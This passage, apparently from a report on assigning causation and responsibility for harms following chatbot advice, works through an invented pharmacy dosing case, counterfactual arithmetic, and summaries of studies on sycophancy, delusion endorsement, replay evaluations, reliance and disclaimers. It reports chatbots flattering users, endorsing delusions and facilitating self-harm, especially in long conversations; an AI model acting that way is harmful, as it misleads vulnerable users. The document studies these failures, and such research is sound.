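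Tracing only the belief can miss a change in whom the user trusts. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) discusses "epistemic drift", in which a person's beliefs lose their connection to the world they share with others. The person may start to trust the chatbot over outside sources, or to see ordinary knowledge as irrelevant compared with what they and the chatbot have worked out in private. The paper criticises explanations based on sycophancy for concentrating on particular beliefs. In a log of such a shift, the user might quote friends and doctors in the first month, dispute their views in the second and stop mentioning them in the third. Shah and Morrin's patient later recalled that he had begun to ignore all advice from his family, friends and doctors.

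If a user's certainty fades during two weeks without the chatbot and returns when they resume, that suggests the chatbot was helping to sustain it. But people often stop because they have gone into hospital, where they also sleep, take medication and talk to staff. Shah and Morrin's patient improved under a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but he was also off the drugs, sleeping again and, at first, taking olanzapine, so we can't tell from his recovery how much the chatbot had contributed.

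## Testing whether a different answer would have changed the outcome

The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if one event had been different. To apply it to the wrong interval in Marta's case, an investigator replaces "every eight hours" with the leaflet's "every twelve hours", keeps everything else the same and asks whether she would still have fallen asleep at the wheel.

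The but-for test fails when two events would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose Marta had asked two chatbots, both had answered eight hours, and either answer alone would have persuaded her. Correcting one answer wouldn't have prevented the accident, because she would have followed the other. The test therefore implies that neither chatbot caused the accident, which can't be right. The investigator can avoid this problem by changing both answers at once. Both answers also count as causes under a broader test that some legal scholars prefer, in which an event must have been a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough for the harm.

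The but-for test also cannot rank joint causes. The wrong interval, Marta's misreading and her brother's call all pass it. An investigator who reports only that the accident wouldn't have happened without the chatbot's error is correct but omits that the same is true of the misreading.

### How likely it is that the answer made the difference

Investigators often can't tell what one user would have done after another answer, but they may know what groups of users did. Suppose 1,000 users receive answer A and 12 of them act harmfully, while only 4 of another 1,000 do so after answer B. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who acted harmfully after A would not have done so after B:

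probability of necessity = (rate after A − rate after B) / rate after A = (12 − 4) / 12 = 67%

The same arithmetic was used to attribute 75% of certain cancers to smoking. The result is the chance that A made the difference in a case picked at random from the 12, not A's share of the blame.

The formula assumes that B harms nobody whom A would have spared. That can easily be false. A stern warning about side effects, for example, may protect most users but lead a few to stop taking a medicine they need. The same two rates, 12 and 4, fit both columns of this table:

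| When the user would act harmfully | Nobody harmed only by B | Three users harmed only by B |
|---|---|---|
| After either answer | 4 | 1 |
| Only after A | 8 | 11 |
| Only after B | 0 | 3 |
| After neither | 988 | 985 |
| Probability of necessity | 8/12 = 67% | 11/12 = 92% |

If B harms some users whom A would not have harmed, 67% is too low. No experiment can show directly which column is right, because each person gets only one of the answers at the decisive moment.

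The formula also assumes no confounding, meaning that the two groups would have behaved alike if they had received the same answer. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 users in a crisis and 2 in 1,000 other users act harmfully, whatever they read. If five ninths of the users who receive A are in a crisis, but only one ninth of those who receive B, the rates will be 12 and 4 in 1,000 even though the answers make no difference. This could happen if a chatbot mirrors its users' mood and so gives its worst answers to people who are already doing badly.

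The 67% estimate is also subject to chance. With 1,000 users in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 89%. With 10,000 in each group and the same rates, the interval would be 52% to 77%. Even a precise estimate describes the average case. The probability would be much lower for a user who had told a friend the day before that they had already made up their mind.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

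The result also depends on what the investigator puts in place of the actual answer. In this invented example, 12 in 1,000 users act harmfully after answer A:

| What replaces answer A | Users per 1,000 who act harmfully | Probability that A was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 15 | No excess harm from A |
| A search engine | 9 | 25% |
| A refusal that refers the user to the leaflet | 6 | 50% |
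| The best available model | 4 | 67% |
| A pharmacist | 2 | 83% |

The chatbot prevented more harm than it caused if the alternative was no answer, but it accounts for five out of six cases if the alternative was a pharmacist. A company and a claimant could therefore both quote this table accurately to support opposing positions.

An experiment with real people shows the same thing. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 American adults make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as dividing savings or estimating a tax bill. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. For each task, they were then randomly assigned to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or one told to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured the gap between the final decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

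Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version, with 77% supporting considerations, brought them closer by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The more sycophantic chatbot was therefore clearly worse than the ordinary one, but not detectably worse than no chatbot.

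Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed wrongly expected even the ordinary chatbot to drive people further apart. The result is a good reason not to assume that a flattering answer pushed a user towards what they did. But the chats lasted about three minutes and mostly concerned money, and an average over such decisions is weak evidence about a person in a crisis.

A human adviser is the hardest comparison to specify. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had said they would rather have AI. The human was another participant, who might be a much worse listener than a close friend or a therapist. To claim that a user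 "would have been better off talking to a person", an investigator needs to establish which person was available and whether the user would have talked to them.

Researchers choose other comparisons for other purposes. The control group in Bean and colleagues' study used whatever they would normally use at home. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave its control group word games so that both groups had a daily task.

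The right comparison depends on the question. To find out whether a flaw in the answer caused the harm, the investigator should compare the answer with a competent one in the same chat. For Marta, that is the same message with its interval changed to the leaflet's. To find out whether the pharmacy should have offered a chatbot, the investigator should compare the chatbot with whatever customers would have used instead. The best model is a fair standard only if it was available at the time. Writing down the comparison before looking at any rates is safest, because it is easy to find one that gives the desired verdict.

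### Changing the user instead of the answer

The investigator can run the same test on the user by keeping the chatbot's answer unchanged and replacing Marta with an ordinary customer who has the same leaflet, about the same medical knowledge and a brother waiting at the station.

Suppose the investigator shows the saved answer to 100 such people. Seventy would take the second tablet after eight hours, but only ten would drive straight afterwards. Most people in Marta's place would have made the same mistake about the interval, so we can explain it without assuming anything unusual about her. Her misreading of the warning was unusual, because few of them would have driven. If instead 60 of the 100 would have driven, replacing Marta would probably not have prevented the accident.

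An ordinary user isn't necessarily a careful one, so the investigator still has to judge separately whether the user was careless.

The test can also mislead when the user was ill. Replacing someone in a manic episode with an ordinary user will nearly always change the outcome, which shows only that the illness was a cause. A different reply might have changed the outcome too. If the illness was visible in the chat, the investigator should also ask what a good reply to that user would have been.

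### Replaying a conversation with another model

A replay test gives a model the real conversation up to a chosen message and records its new reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 589 stretches of conversation, averaging about 19 messages each, from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The stretches came from the same logs that the group had coded earlier.

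For each user message, the model under test received the original transcript up to that point and wrote one reply. An LLM judge scored the reply for one of 16 behaviours. The researchers never added these new replies to the transcript for later tests.

| Share of replies (%) | Original replies | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional behaviour (four codes) | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
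| Endorsing a delusion (one of the four) | 85.4 | 36.7 | 1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 25.0 | 21.8 | 63.2 |

GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, did far better than GPT-4o. It almost never endorsed a delusion, and the 15.6% of its replies that showed delusional behaviour were mostly metaphysical talk. But newer models weren't always better. Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour in 70% of its replies, while GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, did so in only 32%.

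The fall from 86.2% to 50.3% does not show that GPT-4o improved, because the researchers had deliberately picked stretches in which the behaviour was frequent. If a model behaves badly at random in half of its replies, the ten-reply stretches with at least eight bad replies will average 82% bad replies. New replies from the same unchanged model will average 50%.

Selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall. GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies, and the model behind another 26% is unknown. The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so it can't show how the more flattering April 2025 update would have behaved. It also lacked the system prompts and memory that may have influenced the original replies. Moore and colleagues warn that the test may therefore underestimate how often the behaviours occur in some real chats.

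The rerun is a fairer baseline than the original replies for judging the difference between models. GPT-5.4 showed 82% less delusional behaviour than the original replies, but 69% less than the rerun. Even the rerun measures GPT-4o's behaviour only in unusually difficult conversations. For a chat from 2025, GPT-5.4's replies show that a better reply is possible, but not that OpenAI could have supplied it then.

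Longer conversations made the results worse. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 another 350 messages from earlier in the conversation, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to suicidal users, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the same behaviour had already occurred in the chat. An investigator who replays only the end of a long log may therefore conclude too readily that another model would have behaved well.

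For a single case, the investigator should replay each important message many times, because any one reply may be unusually good or bad. *DelusionEval* sampled each reply only once, which is enough for averages over thousands of messages. The starting point also matters. Replaying the last message before the harm shows what would have happened if the company had switched models at that moment. The new model then has to continue a conversation that another model helped create and that it might never have reached by itself.

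A replay shows what the model would have answered, but not what the user would have done next. In *DelusionEval*, the user's next message is always the one they wrote in reply to the original chatbot. A user who received a sceptical reply might have calmed down, argued, regenerated the answer or moved to another chatbot. Mehta and colleagues' estimates of how messages influence each other are averages, so they can't show which of these a particular user would have done.

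The investigator therefore needs two probabilities. Suppose another model gives a safe reply in 80% of replays, and a safe reply would have stopped half of such users:

chance that the other model would have prevented the harm = .80 × .50 = 40%

The replay supplies only the .80. If the investigator leaves out the user's reaction, the answer will look twice as decisive as it was.

### Experiments that change the chatbot

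Randomized experiments can provide some of the missing evidence, because participants react to what the chatbot actually tells them. They also deal with confounding, because they assign participants to chatbots at random.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in its 2026 *Science* version, reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was either sycophantic, endorsing users' behaviour about as often as leading products did, or non-sycophantic. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other one. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who only imagined being in a conflict, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for feeling in the right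 and 1.04 to 1.34 for willingness to repair. Imagined conflicts may therefore exaggerate the effects on people in real ones.

These results are good evidence that a different answer can change a user's judgement after a single conversation. The effects held after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, which suggests that ordinary users are susceptible too. But the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot left people worse off than if they had thought about the conflict alone. It also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

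*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In a single-conversation study with 1,099 people, the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. The outcomes measured differ slightly from those in the *Science* paper, but the contrast suggests that part of the effect in that paper may come from how much its comparison chatbot challenged users.

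In their three-week main trial, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. Over the three weeks, satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The sycophantic group didn't spend measurably less time with other people.

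Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested warmth instead of agreement in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions that differed in how strongly they sought a personal relationship with the user. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On scales of 0 to 100, people with relationship-seeking versions were 6.0 points sadder about the conversations ending and felt 10.3 points better understood than people with versions that avoided a relationship. They relied on the model only 2.7 points more. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so an investigator shouldn't assume that the warmest chatbot has the strongest effect.

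A randomized trial can include comparisons that aren't randomized. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of topics for 28 days. Participants who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. But they chose how long to use it, so growing loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out that the season caused the drop.

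Short experiments can miss effects that change with time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people with a personalised chatbot followed its advice 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less than a control group did in the first session. All groups followed more advice over later sessions, and those whose chatbot drew on a survey about them caught up with the control group.

Some experiments measure beliefs directly. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a chatbot with low sycophancy changed more of novices' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic chatbot did. Such changes are hard to measure. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studies how conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, notes that explaining a belief can itself make people doubt it, so the size of the change may depend on when researchers take the first rating. People may also concede that one of their reasons was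 wrong but still believe in the conspiracy.

Most of these effects are small, but a small average effect can matter for rare and serious outcomes. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and harm occurs only above an extreme threshold, which 1.0% of users pass with a neutral chatbot. If a sycophantic chatbot raised everyone's distress by 0.20 standard deviations, 1.7% would pass it, and the probability of necessity would be about 40%. But none of these trials shows that everyone moves by the same amount or that the outcomes they measured lead to serious harm, so their averages can't be converted into a probability for an actual suicide or psychotic episode.

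### Why the worst cases are out of reach

Researchers can't ethically assign a suicidal person to a chatbot that they expect to encourage suicide, and they design the trials they do run to avoid serious danger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* used relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress, and Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring. Because of these safeguards, there is less evidence about the most serious harms than about milder ones.

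People who are asked for consent beforehand may write differently because they know that researchers will read their chats. The companion-chatbot trial with word games asked participants for access to their conversations only at the end, so that they would use the chatbot more naturally.

Detecting rare harms would also require very large trials. If 1.2 in 1,000 users came to serious harm with one chatbot and 0.4 in 1,000 with another, a trial would need about 20,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers would have to expect about 24 people in the worse group to come to serious harm.

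Simulating conversations avoids the risk of harming real users, but it doesn't show how they would react. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, turned 18 reported cases of severe harm into 2,160 scenarios and tested four models on them. A language model judged that 37% of the replies made further harm more likely. But the simulated users followed scripts in which their condition worsened in stages, so the simulation can't show whether a better reply would have stopped the decline.

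A company can ethically run a trial in the other direction by keeping its current chatbot for half of its users and giving the other half a version it has good reason to think is safer. The trial should have a rule for stopping early if the benefit becomes clear. With enough users and a reliable way to learn what happened to them, it would estimate the two rates in the formula for the probability of necessity. Only companies with very large numbers of users could do this for rare harms.

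## Which parties could have acted at each stage

A different answer would have prevented Marta's accident, but that doesn't settle who should have made sure she got one. The developer that trained the model, the deployer that offered it to customers (here the pharmacy), Marta and people outside the conversation could all have acted. The table gives one action per party for each of the six stages, including some that matter mainly in long conversations.

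| Stage | Developer | Deployer | User | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user tells the model | Train the model to ask for missing facts | Ask "Do you drive?" before any answer about drowsiness | Mention illnesses, medicines and plans | A doctor gives the patient a list of diagnoses and medicines to copy in |
| How the model interprets it | Train the model to point out false assumptions | Reject unreadable photos and ask for another | Correct the chatbot when it restates the problem wrongly | An employer writes templates for routine requests |
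| What the model answers | Reduce hallucination and sycophancy, and test for both in long chats | Display the leaflet's dosing line word for word | Ask which passage supports the answer | A regulator requires tests with real users |
| What the user understands | Train the model to put warnings before reassurance | Try out typical answers on customers | Restate the advice in their own words | A pharmacist has the customer repeat the dose |
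| What the user believes | Train the model to raise evidence against the user's view | Have trained staff review chats that show signs of crisis | Discuss the idea with someone outside the chat | Relatives ask what the chatbot has been telling the user |
| What the user does | Train the model to urge a pause before irreversible steps | Offer a direct line to a pharmacist or crisis service | Check the leaflet before taking the tablet | An employer has a colleague approve risky decisions |

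### How to weigh the cells

After almost any accident, one can think of something that each party might have done. How much a missed action counts against a party depends on four criteria:

- **Control:** whether the party could have taken the action itself. The pharmacy, for example, couldn't retrain the model.
- **Knowledge at the time:** what the party knew or could easily have found out before the harm.
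- **Cost of acting:** money and time, but also the good answers that users would lose.
- **Likely effect:** how often the action would have prevented this kind of harm.

The same error can look different when one considers all customers instead of one. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about doses a year and gets 100 of them wrong. If every customer spent ten seconds checking the leaflet, that would take 278 hours in total. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, though, nearly a third of people never looked beyond AI tools, and at that rate about 32 of the wrong answers would go unchecked. If an engineer could make the chatbot display the dosing line with 40 hours of work, the pharmacy would prevent more errors in less total time than its customers would by checking. But Marta had only one answer to check, and that would still have taken her ten seconds, despite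 the pharmacy's failure.

### Training and instructing the model

Developers have the most control over the model's general habits, some of which come from training, and they can change what that training rewards. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct, and that training on human ratings can increase sycophancy.

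Large improvements are possible, since GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o in the replay tests by Moore and colleagues. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training against sycophancy.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* estimates that a model trained to withhold doubtful answers would also withhold many correct ones. Some users would then go without advice they needed.

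Deployers can instruct the model, though they can't retrain it. HIT Consultant (2025), a health technology news site, reports an experiment in which researchers put made-up medical terms into questions for a chatbot. The model often elaborated on the terms as if they were real. A one-line caution that the user's information might be inaccurate sharply reduced this. A deployer could easily add such a line, although it wouldn't have helped Marta, whose question contained nothing false.

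### Clarifying questions can make users less careful

Users like clarifying questions, which address the omissions that ruined many of the medical conversations in the study by Bean and colleagues. The questions also change how people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used a chatbot for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The chatbot asked half of them two questions before answering. Of each person's three answers, one met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one.

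| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers after questions fit people's preferences better. But acceptance of faulty answers rose almost as much as acceptance of correct ones. People were also more likely to miss an error on a topic the chatbot had asked about. For instance, someone might say they wanted to install the lock themselves and get a suitable one that would arrive in two weeks, although they needed it within one week. Participants accepted 60% of the answers with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error concerned a topic the chatbot hadn't asked about.

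A question about driving could therefore have brought out the fact that Marta omitted, but made her less likely to check the interval. Deployers should still ask such questions when the missing fact could be dangerous, but they can't count on the user to catch errors afterwards.

### Stating uncertainty, showing sources and explaining answers

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the calibration gap was smaller when the wording matched the model's confidence. Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information or a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or for each word.

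Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each reasoning step did not change how often people agreed, but led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided, apparently because they consulted the scores instead. A single score made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

Highlighting words to show a model's uncertainty may mislead people, because the uncertainty can be about the wording rather than the fact. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such highlighting and two other measures on 400 people. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. One group saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, and another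 saw GPT-4o's argument for an answer without the answer itself.

| Form of the advice | Adopted advice that didn't help | Rejected advice that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance but seems to have increased under-reliance, although the increase in rejected good advice wasn't statistically significant. People who saw the highlighting also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. None of the three measures significantly changed how many questions people got right in the end.

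There is better evidence that sources help users avoid wrong answers than that explanations do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people who answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants adopted the wrong answer in nine of those. Over the whole study, there were 11 cases in which ChatGPT gave a wrong answer but the participant got the right one, and in seven of these the participant had checked sources. Participants said good explanations made them rely on an answer more, but a wrong answer can come with a good explanation.

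Blanchard and colleagues also ran a larger controlled experiment that tested explanations and sources separately. They found that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas explanations make it feel complete. But a source helps only if someone reads it and it supports the claim, which was often not the case in the tests by Fan and colleagues.

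### Steps that make users think first

Some designs make users do part of the work before they can rely on the AI. Bo and colleagues' implied answers are an example, and their drawback was clearer in a second task, where people estimated the number of beans in a jar and the chatbot left out the last step of its calculation. The share of people who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored helpful advice rose from 9% to 33%. People also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to their first estimate, as those who saw the full calculation.

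Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tried this approach on writing. They had 34 people use a company document to answer staff questions, with a language model that sometimes hallucinated. Depending on the task, people had to read the document first, highlight the relevant passage or draft their own answer before they saw the model's. These steps improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Some people wrote a correct answer and then pasted the model's text after it, even when the two contradicted each other. People who had to draft their own answers on some tasks also used more of the model's text on tasks without that step, perhaps to make up for the earlier effort.

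Asking users to reflect may not be enough to stop them from accepting a model's errors. In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up their own correct answer in 94 of 203 cases. Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence level but not in the group that got reflection questions. Each group had only 18 people and its improvement was tested separately, so this doesn't prove that confidence levels work better than questions.

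A deployer has to decide which kind of mistake is worse. An extra step makes sense before someone takes a new medicine, but the same step could be dangerous if it delayed a call for an ambulance.

### Limits on long sessions

Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions after the chatbot behaved erratically towards a journalist in 2023. The company had found that long conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

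No trial seems to have tested whether a cap reduces harm to users. A cap would stop a chatbot from building on hundreds of its own earlier messages, but a user can open a new chat and paste in the old story. The viewpoint also warns about abrupt endings. In psychotherapy, premature endings are associated with worse outcomes, and callers to crisis lines often improve while they stay in contact. These findings don't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm, but they are a reason to hand the user over to a person instead of just closing the chat.

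Developers can also try to keep the safeguards working through long conversations. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 in conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Many of the conversations that ended in delusions were far longer than 40 turns.

### Training users

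Yazan and colleagues found that people with higher chatbot literacy were better at identifying the right answer when the chatbot misled them. These people may also differ in other ways, so the finding doesn't show that a course in chatbot literacy would have the same effect.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the programme may still have helped. But it did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice, and few customers of an online pharmacy will ever have that much training.

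Describing where a particular AI system tends to fail looks more promising than teaching general lessons. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which such descriptions helped people spot an AI system's errors in three kinds of task. The pharmacy could have told Marta that its chatbot sometimes gets dosing intervals wrong, if it had tested the chatbot well enough to know.

### What "can make mistakes" achieves

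Many chatbots display a permanent notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This tells a newcomer that errors happen. It doesn't say how often they happen, which answers are doubtful or where to check them. Because the notice appears with every answer, it can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. By Bayes' rule:

odds that an answer is wrong after seeing the notice = odds before × (chance of the notice if wrong / chance of the notice if right) = odds before × 1

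The notice could still make people more careful in general. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The confidence interval for the rate with the warning is wide, from roughly 8% to 32%. The students also took unusually little of the advice, which left little over-reliance for a warning to reduce, so the trial is weak evidence about people who trust chatbots a lot.

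The reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment did better. It was the only one of their three measures that significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice, though not in the bean task. Unlike the standard notice, it was part of each answer and told users to check because the chatbot might not know their situation. But participants saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

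A disclaimer could even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, one of whom said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. This is one anecdote, and the survey's ratings are hard to interpret because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who saw a banner at the top.

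Even if a warning makes people suspicious, they may still accept the error. Zheng and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed the planted errors. Those who had noticed the specific error accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing.

A notice can therefore fairly shift responsibility to the user only if it was noticeable, specified what to check and where, and required a check that this particular user could manage. "Compare the interval with section 3 of your leaflet before the first tablet" would meet these conditions for Marta, and if she had ignored it, more of the responsibility would be hers. "AI can make mistakes" gives her only information that the pharmacy already knew better than she did.

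Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts the disclaimer also advertises the chatbot, and that promoting it as reliable encourages people not to check its answers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) argues that many users will dismiss disclaimers as boilerplate, and that as models improve and errors become rarer, the remaining errors will surprise people more.

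### "User error" or "use error"

People who hold users responsible for checking a chatbot's answers have a reasonable argument. The user knows their own circumstances, decides whether to act and is often the last person who can stop the harm. Chatbots also answer questions on almost any subject, so their designers can't foresee every way someone might misunderstand them. If designers had to prevent every mistake, they would add refusals and extra steps that deprive careful users of good advice.

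The opposing view comes from medical-device engineering, where the usual term is "use error" instead of "user error". IEC 62366-1, the international standard on medical-device usability, applies the term to an action or failure to act that leads to a result the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. The term describes what happened without blaming the user. If nurses sometimes type 50 instead of 5.0 into an infusion pump, the manufacturer should expect this and make the pump require confirmation of an implausible dose. Engineers try to remove a hazard through design first, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. They also watch representative users handle the device before it goes on sale.

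The principle doesn't make manufacturers responsible for what the standard calls abnormal use, which covers deliberate acts that go against the intended use and that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have prevented through design. But a customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about a dose and believes the answer is using the chatbot as intended. The pharmacy could have tested chats like Marta's with readers before the accident and, if most of them missed the warning about driving, moved it to the top.

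The case for holding the user responsible is strongest when the user is a professional at work. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents knows what a real citation looks like, can look it up and is paid to get it right. Courts have treated invented citations in filings as a failure by lawyers to check their work. Better design would still help, since the physicians with 20 hours of training were misled too.

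Professionals also don't always choose how they work. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students who also worked for their university, 35 of whom used language models. Many kept using tools they distrusted because they feared falling behind colleagues who used them, and nobody else saw the time they spent checking the output. If a law firm expects its staff to write briefs twice as fast with AI but allows no time to check them, it shares responsibility for the unchecked citations.

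The argument for user responsibility is much weaker for a distressed person alone at night. Suppose a man who has hardly slept for three days asks a chatbot at three in the morning whether his neighbours are watching him. He has no leaflet to consult, the people he might ask are asleep, and he may already distrust them. His illness impairs the judgement he would need to doubt the chatbot. A warning that the chatbot may flatter him offers limited protection, since in simulations by Chandra and colleagues even perfectly rational users sometimes spiralled after such a warning.

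The companies, by contrast, can prepare for users like him. They know that people in crisis use their chatbots and that safeguards weaken in long conversations, and they can test for both. They can know less about this particular man because, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out, two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. It would be unfair to blame a deployer for missing an illness that never showed in the chat. If he had written that he hadn't slept for days and was hearing voices, the deployer would have much less excuse for a chatbot that agreed with him about the neighbours.

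What people can reasonably expect of a user therefore depends on the situation as well as the person. A lawyer who should have checked a citation at work may also write to the chatbot at three in the morning, when a professional qualification is little help.

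## How courts and regulators divide responsibility

If Marta sued over her broken wrist, a court would decide whether anyone owed her compensation. It would look at many of the same events an investigator would, but only as far as the parties' claims and evidence required. The rules vary between countries and, in the United States, between states.

### Legal terms and the stages they concern

Most lawsuits about harm from chatbots rely on negligence, product liability or both. To prove negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant was careless. Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for some defects in its product even if it took reasonable care.

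| Legal term | Meaning | Stage it mainly concerns | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | An obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people | What the model answers | The pharmacy invited customers to ask about medicines |
| Defect | The product is less safe than people are entitled to expect | How the model interprets the request, what it answers and how clearly | The wrong interval, and perhaps a warning that was easy to miss |
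| Foreseeable misuse | A use that the manufacturer didn't intend but should have expected | What the user tells the model and what the user does | Asking about a dose without reading the leaflet |
| Proximate cause | A cause linked closely and predictably enough to the harm to justify liability | Everything from the answer to the harm | A drowsy customer has a car accident |
| Intervening act | A later act that may break the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm | What the user or someone else does | Marta drives despite the warning |
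| Comparative fault | The claimant's own carelessness, which reduces the compensation | What the user understands, believes and does | She skipped the leaflet and missed the warning |

Proximate cause adds a limit to the but-for test. The call from Marta's brother passes that test, but no court would make him pay damages, because nobody expects that asking for a lift will lead to a broken wrist.

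An intervening act usually doesn't protect a defendant who should have guarded against exactly that act. American courts traditionally treated suicide as breaking the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death, with exceptions, such as when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused an uncontrollable impulse.

The rules on comparative fault can matter more than the facts. Suppose Marta's losses come to $10,000 and she wins a negligence claim, but the jury finds her partly at fault:

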